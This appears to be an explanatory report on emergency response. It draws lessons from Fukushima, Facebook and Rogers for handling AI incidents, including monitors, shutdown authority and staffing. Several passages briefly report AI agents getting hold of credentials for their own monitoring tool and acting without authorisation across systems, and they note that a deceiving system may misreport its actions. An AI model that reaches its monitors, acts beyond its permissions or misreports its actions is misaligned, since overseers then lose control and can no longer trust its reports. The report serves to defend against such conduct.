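The handover to severe accident management guidelines (SAMG) depends on signs that fuel damage has begun or soon will. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency wants the criterion to be unambiguous, easy to use, timely and based on reliable information. These aims can conflict. A single temperature is easy to use, but in some experiments the thermometers above the core did not reflect the temperature of the fuel cladding. The criterion for boiling-water reactors uses water level, but operators also have to judge whether they can restore that level, which partly means predicting whether pumps will start.

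If staff switch from the EOPs to SAMG too early, they may give up on a core they could have saved. If they wait too long, they have less time to protect the containment, and radiation may block access to the places they need to reach. The agency prefers no formal return from SAMG to the EOPs, although staff may still consult the EOPs afterwards. This avoids confusion but makes a premature switch harder to undo.

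The switch to severe accident management guidelines (SAMG) usually also moves command from the control room to the technical support centre. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency calls this transfer a risk in itself and advises against making it until the new decision-maker is ready to make a first decision. In the United States, control room staff can start using the guidelines on their own if the support centre is not yet staffed.

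Damage to the plant or its chain of command triggers the extensive damage mitigation guidelines (EDMG), whatever the state of the fuel. The National Research Council says that in an accident like Fukushima, a US crew would have moved from the EOPs to EDMG or SAMG, depending on the plant's condition. But with the gauges dead, the crew would have had trouble determining that condition. The council thinks EDMG might have helped the crew delay or prevent core damage, but it is not at all sure.

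### Merging the documents

By 1997, owners of boiling-water reactors had combined their emergency procedures and severe accident guidelines into one document. The extensive damage mitigation guidelines (EDMGs) and FLEX came later and were separate from it. After Fukushima, the owners worked on connecting all of these.

The owners approved Revision 3 of the guidelines in January 2013, and four members of the committee responsible describe it in Nuclear Engineering International. Operators can now use EDMG methods and FLEX equipment from within the ordinary procedures, for example to run a steam-driven pump or open a relief valve. They no longer have to decide first that the ordinary procedures have failed. They can also override some automatic protections that would stop a pump they need. New sections cover the spent fuel pool and hydrogen that collects outside the containment.

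Revision 3 also makes core cooling the highest priority whenever operators lower the reactor's pressure. If lowering it further would disable the steam-driven pump cooling the core, they stop and hold the pressure as low as they safely can. The National Research Council puts this pressure at about 1.4 MPa in a long blackout for reactors with one common type of steam-driven pump. The pump still works at this pressure, and operators can later switch to a portable pump faster and with less loss of water.

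This rule addresses the mistake at Fukushima's Unit 3, where operators gave up a working pump before securing its replacement. It is harder to know whether crews would follow the rule under pressure, because the committee members were describing their own work and offer no results from crews using it.

The owners issued Revision 4 in June 2018, five years after Revision 3. The NRC's *Emergency Preparedness Program Frequently Asked Questions* says the revision's improvements include coverage of reactors that are shut down or refuelling, and closer links with FLEX and EDMG.

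### When staff cannot read the symptoms

Every choice described so far depends on an instrument reading. In 1981, researchers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory studied how a long blackout would affect Browns Ferry, a boiling-water plant in Alabama. The National Research Council recounts their warning that operators would be "flying blind" once the batteries had run down and the core was being damaged. This happened at Fukushima in 2011.

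After power was restored at Fukushima, staff could read the instruments again but could not assume the readings were accurate. Some temperature sensors had been hotter than their operating range, and pressure swings and seawater had probably affected the water-level gauges.

The 1997 boiling-water reactor guidelines address one kind of instrument failure. The water-level gauges depend on water in narrow pipes, and they can read too high if the containment is hot enough to boil that water away. Operators therefore check the temperature near the pipes before relying on a gauge. One gauge, for example, can be used only if it reads above 5 inches when the pipes are moderately hot, or above 25 inches when they are very hot.

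The guidelines also tell operators to treat many missing readings as bad ones. If operators cannot determine that hydrogen in the containment is below 6 per cent, they act as if it is above. If they cannot determine the water level, they open the relief valves and pump in water until the pressure shows that enough is getting in. With at least four valves open, the reactor's pressure should stay about 0.34 MPa above the pressure in the part of the containment that receives the steam. If they cannot achieve this difference, they move on to the severe accident guidelines.

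This default replaces a broken instrument with a working one, but operators still need power for the valves, a pump that runs and a pressure gauge they can read. Fukushima's Units 1 and 2 initially had almost none of these. In the 1997 steps, operators also open the valves before they start injecting water, which could empty the reactor if the pumps then fail. Revision 3's rule about core cooling applies to all steps that lower the pressure, so it presumably reduces this danger.

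### Three remedies after Fukushima

Portable power for instruments is the most straightforward remedy because it restores real readings. Connecting it in time is difficult, as it was at Fukushima, so the cables and connectors have to be ready beforehand.

A good emergency instrument can be crude. In 2012 the US nuclear regulator ordered plants to install gauges in their spent fuel pools that identify at least three water levels, each corresponding to a decision: enough for the normal cooling system, enough to shield a person standing beside the pool, and the level at which staff must no longer put off adding water.

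When an instrument gives no reading, staff can estimate the value. The National Research Council recommends software that tracks the reactor's heat and water and suggests what to check next, run on laptops with long-lasting batteries. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency recommends paper copies of the guidance and graphs prepared in advance, so that staff don't have to do complicated calculations during an accident.

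Suppose a core is giving off 5.5 megawatts of heat. At atmospheric pressure, turning a kilogram of boiling water into steam takes about 2.26 megajoules, so the core boils away 5.5 ÷ 2.26, or about 2.4 kilograms a second, which is nearly 9 tonnes an hour. If there were 18 tonnes of water above the fuel at the last good reading, the fuel will be exposed about two hours after that reading, or sooner if there is also a leak. The warning about Unit 1 that Yoshida missed was an estimate of this kind.

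The remaining remedy is a default action, as in the 1997 guidelines. A default keeps people from waiting for information that may never come, but a bad one can disable a system because a signal was lost, as the valve logic of Unit 1's isolation condensers did. Before choosing a default, planners should consider what it would do if the instrument had failed and everything else was working.

### Facebook and Rogers

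On 4 October 2021, Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp were unreachable for about six hours. According to the company, a command during routine maintenance disconnected all its data centres from each other. An automatic check should have blocked the command but had a bug.

Facebook's name servers, which tell other computers where to find its sites, then made matters worse. They were designed to withdraw from the internet if they could not reach the data centres, on the reasonable assumption that a server with this problem was faulty. This time the fault was elsewhere, and all the servers withdrew together. Without them, many of the tools engineers normally used to investigate failures stopped working. Facebook's out-of-band access was also down, so the company had to send engineers to the data centres, where strict security made it slower to get in and gain permission to change the equipment.

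Rogers, one of Canada's largest telephone and internet companies, had a failure on 8 July 2022 that lasted about 26 hours and affected more than 12 million customers. During an upgrade, staff removed a filter that limited how much routing information reached the routers at the centre of the network. The extra information overwhelmed the routers, and they crashed. Debit payments failed across the country, and many people could not call emergency services. Because the radio masts were still working, some phones showed a signal and did not switch to another company's network.

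Rogers' engineers managed the network over the same central routers that had crashed. Many staff also used Rogers for their own phones and internet, so they had trouble reaching each other. According to a review by Xona Partners for Canada's telecommunications regulator, engineers took 14 hours to find the cause, largely because they could not access the routers' error logs. Rogers later began separating its management network from the one customers use.

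The case for out-of-band access is strong, because in both failures it took engineers hours to get to where they could start work. But Facebook's experience shows that a second route is not enough. Staff need to know that it does not share a login, a name server or a network with the main route, and the best way to check is to switch off the main route and try the second.

For AI, the second route should at least let staff see which systems are running and stop them. But an agent that finds the route could use or block it, and OpenAI's agents did get hold of credentials for their own monitoring tool. Staff should therefore keep the emergency-stop credentials where no agent can reach them, perhaps on a physical key in a locked drawer, with paper instructions beside it.

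### A decision table for AI incidents

An AI operator could copy Farley's method and check a few functions in a fixed order:

1. Can staff stop the AI systems?
2. Are the systems staying within their permissions?
3. Can staff see what the systems are doing?
4. Are the services that people depend on still working?

This order suits a developer testing powerful agents. A hospital that uses a model only to sort scans would probably start with the last question.

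The table below follows the developer's order. Most procedures in its last column correspond to damage states from the previous section, such as the loss of monitoring. "Contain one run" is a smaller procedure for an agent whose misbehaviour seems to affect only one system.

| Observed symptom | Immediate action | Check | Next procedure |
|---|---|---|---|
| An AI system keeps working after staff stop it | Cut its network access and credentials by the out-of-band route, then its power if necessary | Does a record it cannot reach, such as the cloud provider's usage meter, show that it has stopped? | Controls bypassed |
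| Staff cannot log in, or their tools do not respond | Switch to out-of-band access and pause high-risk agents | Which AI systems are still running? | Login lost |
| Unauthorised actions in two systems | Pause all agents that share a model, login or service with either system, and save the logs | Did one agent, credential or message channel reach both? | Controls bypassed, unless staff can show that the events are unrelated |
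| Unauthorised action in one system | Pause that run and revoke its credentials | Do other systems, or alerts from the past month, show anything similar? | Contain one run, or the row above if there is a match |
| A monitor goes silent | Pause high-risk agents and have people check the output of essential systems | Does a harmless test event raise an alarm? | Monitoring lost |
| Logs disagree | Act on the worse version and copy both to storage that no agent can reach | Which version does a third record, such as network traffic, support? | Monitoring lost, or controls bypassed if someone or something altered a log |
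| A model stops answering, or its answers are suddenly wrong | Switch to the fallback | Does the fallback pass a set of questions with known answers? | No outside models, or model withdrawn if it is unsafe |

The table is an inference from the nuclear and digital cases, and nobody has tested it. Its default of pausing when in doubt matches OpenAI's new rule for alerts.

Staff should read the table from the top, start with the first row that matches, and return to the top whenever a new symptom appears. They should leave a procedure only when they have evidence that the problem is gone. A quiet hour is weak evidence, as the lull before OpenAI's second alert in July showed.

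The table might have helped OpenAI on 5 July. If the staff who repaired the shared service had searched the past month's alerts, they would have found the message board as well. They would then have known about unauthorised actions in two systems and had a reason to keep the tests off until somebody had explained both. This would have been harder than it looks in hindsight, because staff would first have had to accept that hacking in a hacking test could be unauthorised.

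For the row on logs, operators need a source that the AI system could not have changed. They cannot rely only on the system's own reports and visible reasoning, because a system that is malfunctioning or deceiving them may misreport its actions.

If no trustworthy record exists, staff can make an estimate similar to the one for boiling water. They start from the last reading they trust and assume that the agent has worked at full speed ever since, using every permission it had. An agent that can send 20 commands a minute could have sent 3,600 in three hours. Staff can use this estimate to decide which passwords to replace and which machines to inspect, but they can't use it to determine what the agent did.

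### The cost of false alarms

If staff act on every symptom, they will often stop systems that are working properly. Suppose a company runs 1,000 agent tasks a day, and 1 in 10,000 is dangerous. Its monitor catches 99 per cent of the dangerous tasks and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the safe ones. The monitor will raise about ten false alarms a day and a real one about every ten days. Only about one alarm in a hundred will be real, so the on-call engineer will soon expect every alarm to be false.

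The table compares letting staff act on this monitor alone with requiring two monitors to agree first. It assumes that the monitors are equally good and make mistakes independently.

| Rule | False alarms | Dangerous tasks caught | Alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One monitor is enough | 10 a day | 99 per cent | About 1 in 100 |
| Two monitors must agree | 1 every 10 days | 98 per cent | About half |

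If ten false alarms a day each lead staff to pause the task in question for half an hour, the company loses five hours of one agent's work a day, which is trivial among a thousand tasks. Stopping every agent in the company each time would idle all of them for five hours a day, and somebody would switch the monitor off within a week. A sensible policy is therefore to pause one task on a single alarm and to stop everything only when two independent signs agree. For the same reason, the decision table treats trouble in two systems as much more serious than trouble in one.

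These numbers are invented, and real monitors will probably do worse. Two monitors built on similar language models may make the same mistakes, which would make their agreement weaker evidence than it seems. The rule also fails if one monitor is dead, because the two can then never agree. The company can avoid this by counting a silent monitor as an alarm, much as the boiling-water guidelines treat an unknown hydrogen level as a high one.

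That default, however, lets anyone who can block a monitor, whether an attacker or a careless technician, stop the agents. This hardly matters for a test of hacking skills, which can run tomorrow instead. But stopping the hospital's scan-sorting model could delay an urgent diagnosis, so the hospital would do better to keep the model running for a while and have a radiologist look through the queue for anything that cannot wait.

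## Sharing people, equipment and authority between failing systems

Farley's status trees rank the problems within one reactor. If three reactors are failing, somebody also has to decide which one gets the only spare pump and where to send an electrician, who can work at only one reactor at a time. The operators in each control room can see only their own gauges, so these decisions move to the emergency centre, where staff have to compare the reactors without seeing them directly.

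The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Post-Fukushima Action Implementation at Nuclear Installations* (2023) collected 40 lessons from changes that nuclear operators had made after the accident. More of the lessons concerned the emergency centre than the control room, but this is only weak evidence of where the problems lie, because the operators chose what to submit. The agency also found that nearly all the new measures for limiting an accident needed people to carry them out. A site that buys more portable pumps therefore also needs more people available when it uses them all.

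### Fukushima Daini

Fukushima Daini, 12 kilometres south of Fukushima Daiichi, had four reactors running at full power on 11 March 2011. Eight buildings on its seaward side, two for each reactor, housed the equipment that passed the reactors' heat to the sea. The tsunami broke through their steel doors and damaged every building except one at Unit 3.

Daini kept one outside power line, its batteries and a few diesel generators, so operators could still read their instruments. But Units 1, 2 and 4 had lost every means of removing their heat. The table draws on Kawamura and Narabayashi's *Improved Nuclear Emergency Management System Reflecting Lessons Learned from the Emergency Response* (2021) and on INPO's review. A "train" is one of a reactor's two duplicate sets of cooling equipment, A and B.

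| Unit | Heat removal after the tsunami | What train B needed | Heat removal restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | Power and two new motors | 01:24, 14 March |
| 2 | None | Power | By 15:42, 14 March |
| 3 | Train B still worked | Nothing | Never lost |
| 4 | None | Power and one new motor | By 15:42, 14 March |

The operators first had to gain time. Steam-driven pumps fed the reactors at high pressure, and at 16:15 the operators of Unit 1 began lowering the pressure while its pump still worked. From midnight they could use the makeup pumps, which normally top up the plant's water but were included in the accident plans as a backup for injecting water into a reactor, though not designed for it. The fuel stayed covered throughout, whereas Daiichi's Unit 3 lost its cooling during the same kind of switch between pumps.

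The heat was now collecting in the containment. Unit 1's pool of water reached 100 °C at 05:22 on 12 March and could no longer condense the steam. From time to time, operators switched the makeup pumps to spraying the containment, which slowed the rise in pressure. By 18:30 they had prepared the vents in case spraying was not enough.

Meanwhile nobody knew what was broken. Masuda Naohiro, the site superintendent, was reluctant to send people to the shore while aftershocks continued. *The Heroic Mission to Save Fukushima Daini*, an article based on interviews with the plant's managers ten years later, describes how he wrote the time and strength of each aftershock on a whiteboard until everyone could see that they were coming further apart. At about 22:00, with a tsunami warning still in effect, he sent out four teams of ten. They finished at around 05:00, about 14 hours after the first wave.

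Once staff knew what was damaged, they could rank the repairs. They chose train B at each of the three units because it needed fewer new motors than train A. Unit 3 could wait. Staff initially planned to start with Unit 2, which needed no new motors, but they moved Unit 1 ahead of it when Unit 1's containment pressure rose faster. They restored cooling to Unit 1 about two hours before they would have had to vent it.

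Headquarters found two of the three motors in a factory's stock, took the third from another TEPCO plant, and obtained a spare for each type. A military aircraft and several trucks delivered them by the morning of 13 March, after a detour lengthened by wrong directions. TEPCO's staff could not unload the motors because contractors had always done that work, so the few contractors still on site unloaded and installed them. That day about 200 people laid 9 kilometres of cable by hand, weighing about 45 tonnes. The job would normally have taken 20 people with machinery a month.

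Accounts differ on where the power came from. According to the interviews, the inspection teams wanted to supply the other reactors from Unit 3, which was close by. Masuda refused to risk overloading the one healthy cooling system and had the cable run from a waste-processing building 800 metres away. Kawamura and Narabayashi list that building and some generator trucks, but also Unit 3's power panels. They worked from records made during the emergency, so they are probably right about the wiring. Masuda may have ruled out only the panels that Unit 3's own cooling depended on. His caution was sensible in either case, because drawing too much power from a healthy system can make it fail too.

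The superintendent had twelve teams under him, divided by function rather than by reactor. Experienced operators went to each control room as liaison officers, which left the crews free to run the plant. In the emergency centre, one whiteboard showed the power, pumps and water available at all four units. Staff also posted when they expected each containment to reach its pressure limit, so they could compare deadlines. Yoshida's staff at Daiichi could not do this on the first night.

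### How much was luck?

Daini was lucky in several ways. The tsunami spared one power line and one of eight buildings, and a factory happened to have two suitable motors. The tsunami also came on a weekday afternoon. INPO concluded that if it had come at night or on a weekend, neither Daini nor Daiichi would have had enough people for the first few hours.

*The Crisis Response at the Other FUKUSHIMA* (Nakanishi, 2022) emphasises the staff instead, crediting how they made sense of events, felt safe to speak and communicated across groups. These probably helped, but a comparison of two plants cannot separate their effect from that of the surviving power line. The formal organisation explains even less, because Daiichi had the same twelve-team structure.

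Luck probably made the largest difference, because without power and instruments Masuda's staff could not have ranked the units confidently. Skill mattered most in the first hours, when operators changed pumps without uncovering the fuel, and again when managers sent out the inspection teams and moved Unit 1 ahead of Unit 2. At the end, the plant came close to venting, but not to a meltdown. Mishima Takaki, who ran operations, was confident that the fuel was undamaged and that venting would have released little radioactivity. He worried more about the panic it would cause so soon after Daiichi.

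### Counting pumps and people in the United States

After Fukushima, the NRC inspected emergency preparations at all 104 US reactors. Scientific American's *U.S. Nuclear Plants Not Fully Equipped to Handle Extreme Events* lists some of the findings. Diablo Canyon in California had two reactors but only one diesel-driven pump for emergency cooling water, and the pump could serve only one reactor. The plant's six emergency generators were all in the same area. The plan at Arkansas Nuclear One covered the loss of outside power at one unit, without an earthquake or other threat at the same time. At Oconee in South Carolina, the pumps for flooded buildings had plugs that did not fit any nearby socket. The NRC said that plants had fixed these problems or scheduled the work.

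Anyone could have found the gap at Diablo Canyon by comparing the number of pumps with the number of reactors. The gap persisted because regulations generally dealt with one reactor at a time, and one pump was enough for one reactor.

The NRC then asked plants to count people in the same way. The Nuclear Energy Institute, an industry association, published a method for this, NEI 12-01, in 2012. Planners assume that one event has cut off AC power at every unit, that only the smallest permitted shift is on site, that nobody else can get in for six hours, and that access stays limited until 24 hours after the event. They check whether the people present could do everything the procedures require, which reveals any plan that needs one person in two places at once.

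Based on Daini's experience, Kawamura and Narabayashi suggest allowing 12 hours before staff can use portable equipment and seven days before they can count on outside help. The seven-day figure is deliberately cautious, since Daini's motors arrived in less than two days. TEPCO has decided to keep 40 to 50 extra people available on every shift.

An AI operator can copy this exercise with little effort. The operator assumes that every important system has failed while its smallest on-call team is on duty, perhaps two engineers early on a Sunday, and writes down who does what in the first six hours. If both engineers are assigned to three tasks at 04:00, the plan covers only one system, and the operator should say so.

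### One commander and a few teams

Twelve teams are too many for one person to direct. Kawamura and Narabayashi think the structure works when the written procedures fit the accident, since each team can do its part, but that everything goes to the chief when they don't fit. At Daini, one team collected information, another predicted what the reactors would do, and two more planned operations and repairs, so only the superintendent had the job of combining their work into a plan.

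A recommended approach is to adapt the Incident Command System, which US fire services developed for wildfires and other agencies adopted for disasters. One incident commander is in charge of sections for operations, planning, logistics and finance, which can grow or shrink with the emergency. Each person reports to one supervisor, and each supervisor should have three to seven direct reports, ideally about five, a limit called the span of control. The response runs in set periods, often of 12 or 24 hours, each with its own plan, and the outgoing team briefs its replacements.

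Kawamura and Narabayashi's nuclear version puts planning under one director and has a separate team communicate with governments and the press. It moves logistics to headquarters so that people on the site do not have to search for equipment such as motors. The Kashiwazaki-Kariwa plant has introduced the system and, according to the paper, has used it successfully in drills in which several reactors fail and the participants do not know the scenario beforehand. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because Kawamura works for TEPCO, which owns the plant, and a drill is much easier than responding to a real disaster such as a tsunami.

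Software companies have borrowed the idea for outages. Google, for example, assigns command, changes to the systems, communication and planning to different people. This separation matters because the best engineer present tends to start working on the fix, which leaves nobody in charge.

When several AI systems fail at once, it would be better to have one team per system and keep the scarce specialists in a central pool. A team leader responsible for one whole system can say what it needs and by when. The commander, who sees all the requests, decides who gets, for example, the only database expert. Every leader will argue that their own system is the urgent one, so the commander needs a rule for comparing their requests.

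### Which system comes first

The rule below is an inference from Daini and the theory of scheduling, and nobody has tested it on AI incidents.

1. On every system, take any step that needs only minutes and prevents harm or buys time.
2. For each system, estimate the time left before serious harm and the time the repair will take. Set aside any system that the team cannot repair in time, and return to it later if a repair would still help.
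3. Repair the others in order of deadline, earliest first.
4. If the team cannot meet all the deadlines, drop the system whose failure would do the least harm and check again.
5. Start again whenever an estimate changes.

Step 3 orders repairs by deadline because, if any order meets all the deadlines, the earliest-first order does too, provided that the team does one repair at a time and could start on any of them now. Suppose a team repairs two systems one after the other, starts with the less urgent one, and still meets both deadlines. If it swaps them, the urgent repair finishes sooner. The other repair now finishes when the urgent one would have, which is before the urgent deadline and therefore before its own. Repeating such swaps turns any order that meets all the deadlines into the earliest-first order, with every deadline still met.

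Suppose a hospital has one repair team, and a faulty update disrupts three AI systems at 09:00. The model that sorts scans has stopped, and radiologists can manage the queue by hand until about 14:00, after which they will probably miss something urgent. An agent that orders medicines has mixed up doses. Staff pause it immediately, but the wards will run short of medicines at 13:00 unless it is working by then. The chatbot that books appointments is also down, and its busiest hour begins at 10:00.

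| System | Harm begins | Repair takes | If repaired in time | Possible harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appointment chatbot | 10:00 | 2 hours | Impossible | Annoyed patients |
| Medicine agent | 13:00 | 1 hour | Wards stay supplied | Missed doses |
| Scan-sorting model | 14:00 | 3 hours | Queue stays safe | A missed emergency |

If the team goes only by the time left, it starts with the chatbot and finishes at 11:00, an hour too late. It then repairs the medicine agent by 12:00 and the scan model by 15:00, an hour after the danger begins. Under the rule, the team repairs the medicine agent by 10:00, the scan model by 13:00 and the chatbot by 15:00, meeting both serious deadlines. If it goes by severity alone, it starts with the scan model and finishes the medicine agent at exactly 13:00, with no margin for delay.

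Suppose the engineers realise at 11:00 that the scan repair will take five hours instead of three, so it won't finish until 15:00. Reordering the repairs won't help, because the scan model is already first. The hospital has to push back the deadline, perhaps by calling in another radiologist to read the queue. Daini's operators similarly gained time for the cable crews by spraying the containments.

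The rule's deadlines are guesses, so staff should use the earliest plausible time of harm and the longest plausible repair time. For a misbehaving agent, nobody may know how much time is left. Staff should treat it as zero and contain the agent in step 1, before any repair, because an active agent can cause more systems to fail. Severity is also hard to judge at night with a manager on the phone, so doctors, not the on-call engineers, should sort the hospital's systems into two or three severity classes beforehand.

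Staff also need to look for repairs that several systems depend on. If all three of the hospital's systems need the same login service, repairing it is a single job with the earliest of the three deadlines. After the faulty CrowdStrike update of 2024, one of Delta Air Lines' main difficulties was that its crew-tracking software could not keep up with the number of changed flights. While the airline did not know where its pilots were, the thousands of computers it had repaired were of limited use.

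### Working out the rota

More failing systems require more people, but not in proportion. Suppose each system needs four people: a leader, an engineer who controls the system, an investigator, and someone who helps users with the fallback. Suppose the central command has five: the commander, a planner, someone for supplies and staffing, someone for outside contacts, and an adviser whose only task is to look for what the others have missed. INPO notes that Daiichi's control rooms lacked such an adviser, although the industry had identified the need after Three Mile Island.

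Staffing *s* systems in two 12-hour shifts takes 2 × (4*s* + 5) people. One system needs 18 people and three need 34. The central command stays the same size, so each additional system adds eight people.

| Failing systems | On duty at once | Two crews | Three crews | Four crews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 18 | 27 | 36 |
| 2 | 13 | 26 | 39 | 52 |
| 3 | 17 | 34 | 51 | 68 |
| Hours per person per week | | 84 | 56 | 42 |

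Two crews can manage for a few days, but they have no days off and no cover for illness. If the incident may last more than a week, the operator needs at least three crews. One commander can also supervise only so many people. With three systems, seven people report directly to the commander, three team leaders and four central staff. A fourth system would require a deputy to take charge of the team leaders.

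Many companies don't have 34 suitable people. A company with 20 has ten for each shift. Five of them fill the central roles, and the other five are enough for only one system. The company can combine some roles, borrow staff under a contract signed beforehand, or decide in advance which systems to switch off. Switching systems off is often the most realistic choice, but the company should also count the people needed to run the manual fallback.

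A response team can have enough people but too few with a particular skill. At Daini, connecting the cables to the motors depended on an experienced engineer from a contractor. Similarly, a rota might have 34 names but only one person who can restore the login service. Planners should therefore list who can do each essential task and make sure that at least two of them are on different shifts.

Set shifts also require somebody to send people home. Some of Daiichi's managers stayed awake for up to 36 hours and then, according to INPO, began to lose consciousness in their chairs. At Daini, Masuda reportedly did not sleep for the 100 hours until cooling was restored. The true figure must be lower, since all four reactors had cooling again after about 73 hours, but it is still far too long for the person making every important decision. Staff there did not start taking turns to go home until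 24 March. Doctors later diagnosed post-traumatic stress disorder in more than 100 of about 500 responders, though many had also lost their homes or feared for their families.

For the handover, the outgoing leader should write down what is running, what has failed, what the team has tried, the next deadline, and who holds which credentials. The two leaders should then go through the list together, with enough overlap for questions. If an agent may be reading the company's messages, they should do this on paper or over a channel the agent cannot reach. The list should also include past alerts, which might have helped OpenAI's responders on 5 July.

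### Who may shut down a model

Nuclear plants differ in who can authorise drastic steps. In US boiling-water reactors, the shift manager decides whether to vent the containment, with advice from the emergency centre. At Daiichi, the site superintendent had to give permission. But the control-room crews there could turn off Unit 1's condensers and stop Unit 3's last working pump without an independent check, and INPO criticises the lack of one. These cases suggest letting junior staff act quickly against a danger but requiring a second opinion before anyone removes what may be the last protection.

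For AI systems, that could mean the following division, which is again an inference and not a published standard.

| Decision | Who may take it | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Pause one agent or test | Anyone on call | None; they report it afterwards |
| Stop every use of a model in the company | The incident commander | A deputy decides if the commander does not answer within 15 minutes |
| Stop a system that patients or the public depend on | The commander and the head of the service | Either may act alone if the system is already doing harm |
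| Switch off a monitor or the last fallback | The commander | Someone outside the team agrees |
| Restart | A senior manager who did not order the stop | Evidence that the cause is gone |

The people named need the means to act as well as permission. An engineer who is allowed to stop a model but has to ask another department for the password cannot stop it alone. Out-of-band access should work for whoever is on duty.

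Authority is harder to settle between companies. A developer may supply one model to thousands of customers, who run it through several cloud providers. The developer can withdraw the model from everyone, each customer can stop using it, and a cloud provider can cut off the machines, but none of them can give orders to the others. The Incident Command System addresses this with unified command, in which organisations with separate legal powers agree on common goals and a single plan while each keeps authority over its own people.

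For a shared model, the developer should lead on whether the model is safe, because the developer can see its behaviour across all customers. Each customer should lead on what happens to its own service. The developer, its customers and anyone else the model might harm each need a contact who answers at any hour, not just a mailbox like the one that received OpenAI's warning to Australia.

The customer may still want to stop when the developer thinks the alarm is false. In that case, the customer should always be able to stop its own use without asking. It should also be able to require the developer to stop the customer's agents on the developer's servers within a time stated in the contract. The customer bears the consequences of a mistaken stop, so there is little reason to let the developer overrule its decision.

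The opposite disagreement is harder. Suppose the developer finds that a model can be tricked into leaking data and wants to withdraw it immediately, but the hospital needs three hours to move its radiologists to the manual queue. If the danger extends to people outside the hospital, or harm is already occurring, the developer should decide, since the hospital cannot accept a risk on behalf of strangers. Otherwise the developer should wait the three hours and restrict the model in the meantime, for example by cutting its access to other systems and having a person check every answer.

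Customers will be tempted to ask for long notice periods, and a developer that grants them all can't withdraw a model quickly. Contracts should therefore limit the delay to a few hours and require the customer to show in a drill that it needs that time. A developer's power to stop a model everywhere is also dangerous, because one mistaken decision could disable thousands of services at once, much as CrowdStrike's update did. Unless harm is spreading, it would be safer to withdraw the model in stages, starting with the uses that have a working fallback.

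### When the responders are AI systems too

Companies short of people will want to fill some roles with AI agents, with good reason: agents don't get tired on the third night, and they can read logs much faster than people. But if one of the failing systems is an AI model, agents built on that model will fail too.

If agents take over two of the four roles for each system in the rota above, three systems need 2 × (2 × 3 + 5), or 22 people instead of 34. If the shared model goes down, the company has three failing systems, which is the emergency the rota was written for, and is immediately short of 12 responders.

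An agent that misbehaves while responding to an incident is worse than one that stops, because responders need wide access to logs, credentials and controls. A faulty agent with that access could reach more than the systems it is supposed to repair. Even a well-behaved agent may make the same mistakes as the system it is checking.

A company can reduce these risks by following Hugging Face's advice to have a tested fallback model ready, preferably one from another developer. It can limit the agents to reading and suggesting, so that only people change systems or decide to stop them. It can also name a person for every role an agent fills, then check whether enough of those people could come in on the same night.

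## Holding out through a long outage and restarting

A full rota shows who will be on duty, but not how long the organisation can hold out. This coping time depends on which supply or capacity runs out first, such as water, battery charge, diesel fuel, or room for people to wait safely. A supply that staff can replace as fast as they use it does not limit the coping time.

### Decay heat after an hour and a day

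For a reactor the first supply to calculate is water. The Way–Wigner formula, an old rule of thumb, estimates decay heat from the time since shutdown, *t*, and the time the reactor had been running before that, *T*, both in seconds:

heat ÷ full output = 0.0622 × (*t*^−0.2 − (*t* + *T*)^−0.2)

Each of the six reactors at Zaporizhzhia in Ukraine gives off 3,000 megawatts (MW) of heat at full output. If one has run for a year, then an hour after shutdown *t* is 3,600 and the formula gives 0.0622 × (0.194 − 0.032), or about 1 per cent of full output. That is 30 MW, enough to boil away about 13 kilograms of water a second at 2.26 megajoules per kilogram.

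| Time since shutdown | Share of full output | Heat | Water boiled away per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 1.0 per cent | 30 MW | 48 tonnes |
| 1 day | 0.44 per cent | 13 MW | 21 tonnes |
| 1 week | 0.24 per cent | 7 MW | 11 tonnes |
| 3 years | 0.009 per cent | 0.3 MW | 0.4 tonnes |

This adds up to about 63 tonnes in the first hour and 690 tonnes, roughly a quarter of an Olympic swimming pool, in the first day. The calculation assumes that the water is already boiling at atmospheric pressure and that no steam condenses and runs back. More detailed methods can differ from this formula by tens of per cent, and the three-year row is only an order-of-magnitude estimate.

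The core's heat output falls by more than half between the first hour and the end of the first day, then takes more than a week to halve again. Cooling the core through the first day therefore helps a lot even if the cooling then fails, because the same amount of water will last more than twice as long.

### From a fixed number of hours to three phases

The US station-blackout rule, in force since 1988, produced coping periods of 4 to 8 hours. The NRC counts the period from the loss of power until AC power returns to at least one of the circuits that supply the equipment for a safe shutdown. eCFR's *Loss of all alternating current power* bases the period on factors concerning the generators and the grid, not on how long the core could last. The period is essentially a forecast of how long the repair will take, and the plant's engineers then have to show that the water and batteries will last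 that long. If their assumptions change during the plant's life, the NRC expects them to recalculate the period.

A plant can skip this analysis if it has another source of AC power and has shown by test that the source can supply the shutdown equipment within ten minutes. If a site's units do not share emergency generators, the source needs only enough capacity for a blackout at any one unit, but at Fukushima three running reactors lost AC power within minutes of each other.

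The NRC task force found other omissions in the rule (Miller, Cubbage and colleagues, 2011, *The Near-Term Task Force Review of Insights from the Fukushima Dai-ichi Accident*). The rule did not require plants to cool their spent fuel during a blackout, or require pressurised-water reactors to protect the seals on their main coolant pumps. Without cooling, these seals can leak, and the reactor then loses water faster than it would from boiling alone. The rule also did not cover hydrogen or venting, because its purpose was to prevent fuel damage.

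Miller and colleagues proposed three stages for coping with a blackout. For the first eight hours, a plant would rely on installed equipment that needed only routine actions from the operators, since the cause of the blackout might also have made the site hard to work in. The operators would then be free to restore power or set up portable equipment, which would have to last until 72 hours after the blackout began. By then, a prepared set of equipment would arrive from elsewhere, even if the roads were badly damaged. Several plants could share one set if the same earthquake or hurricane was unlikely to hit them all. Engineers would have to use cautious estimates for the first eight hours but could use realistic ones for the rest.

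The task force also wanted the equipment for the first eight hours kept in watertight enclosures or 5 to 6 metres above the flood level the plant was designed for. It had noticed that Fukushima's Units 5 and 6, which stood on higher ground, lost all but one of their diesel generators even though the water around them was only about a metre deep. A slightly higher flood can do far more damage, which Miller and colleagues call a cliff-edge effect. The rule the NRC eventually adopted is weaker on this point.

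The Nuclear Regulatory Commission kept the stages but, instead of setting a number of hours for each, required each one to last until the next is working. According to the National Research Council, the order behind FLEX requires plants to use installed equipment first, then portable equipment and supplies kept on site, and finally enough outside resources to continue indefinitely. A 2019 amendment to the Code of Federal Regulations made the order a general requirement. The industry also opened two national stores of equipment, in Memphis and Phoenix, which are meant to supply any US plant within 24 hours.

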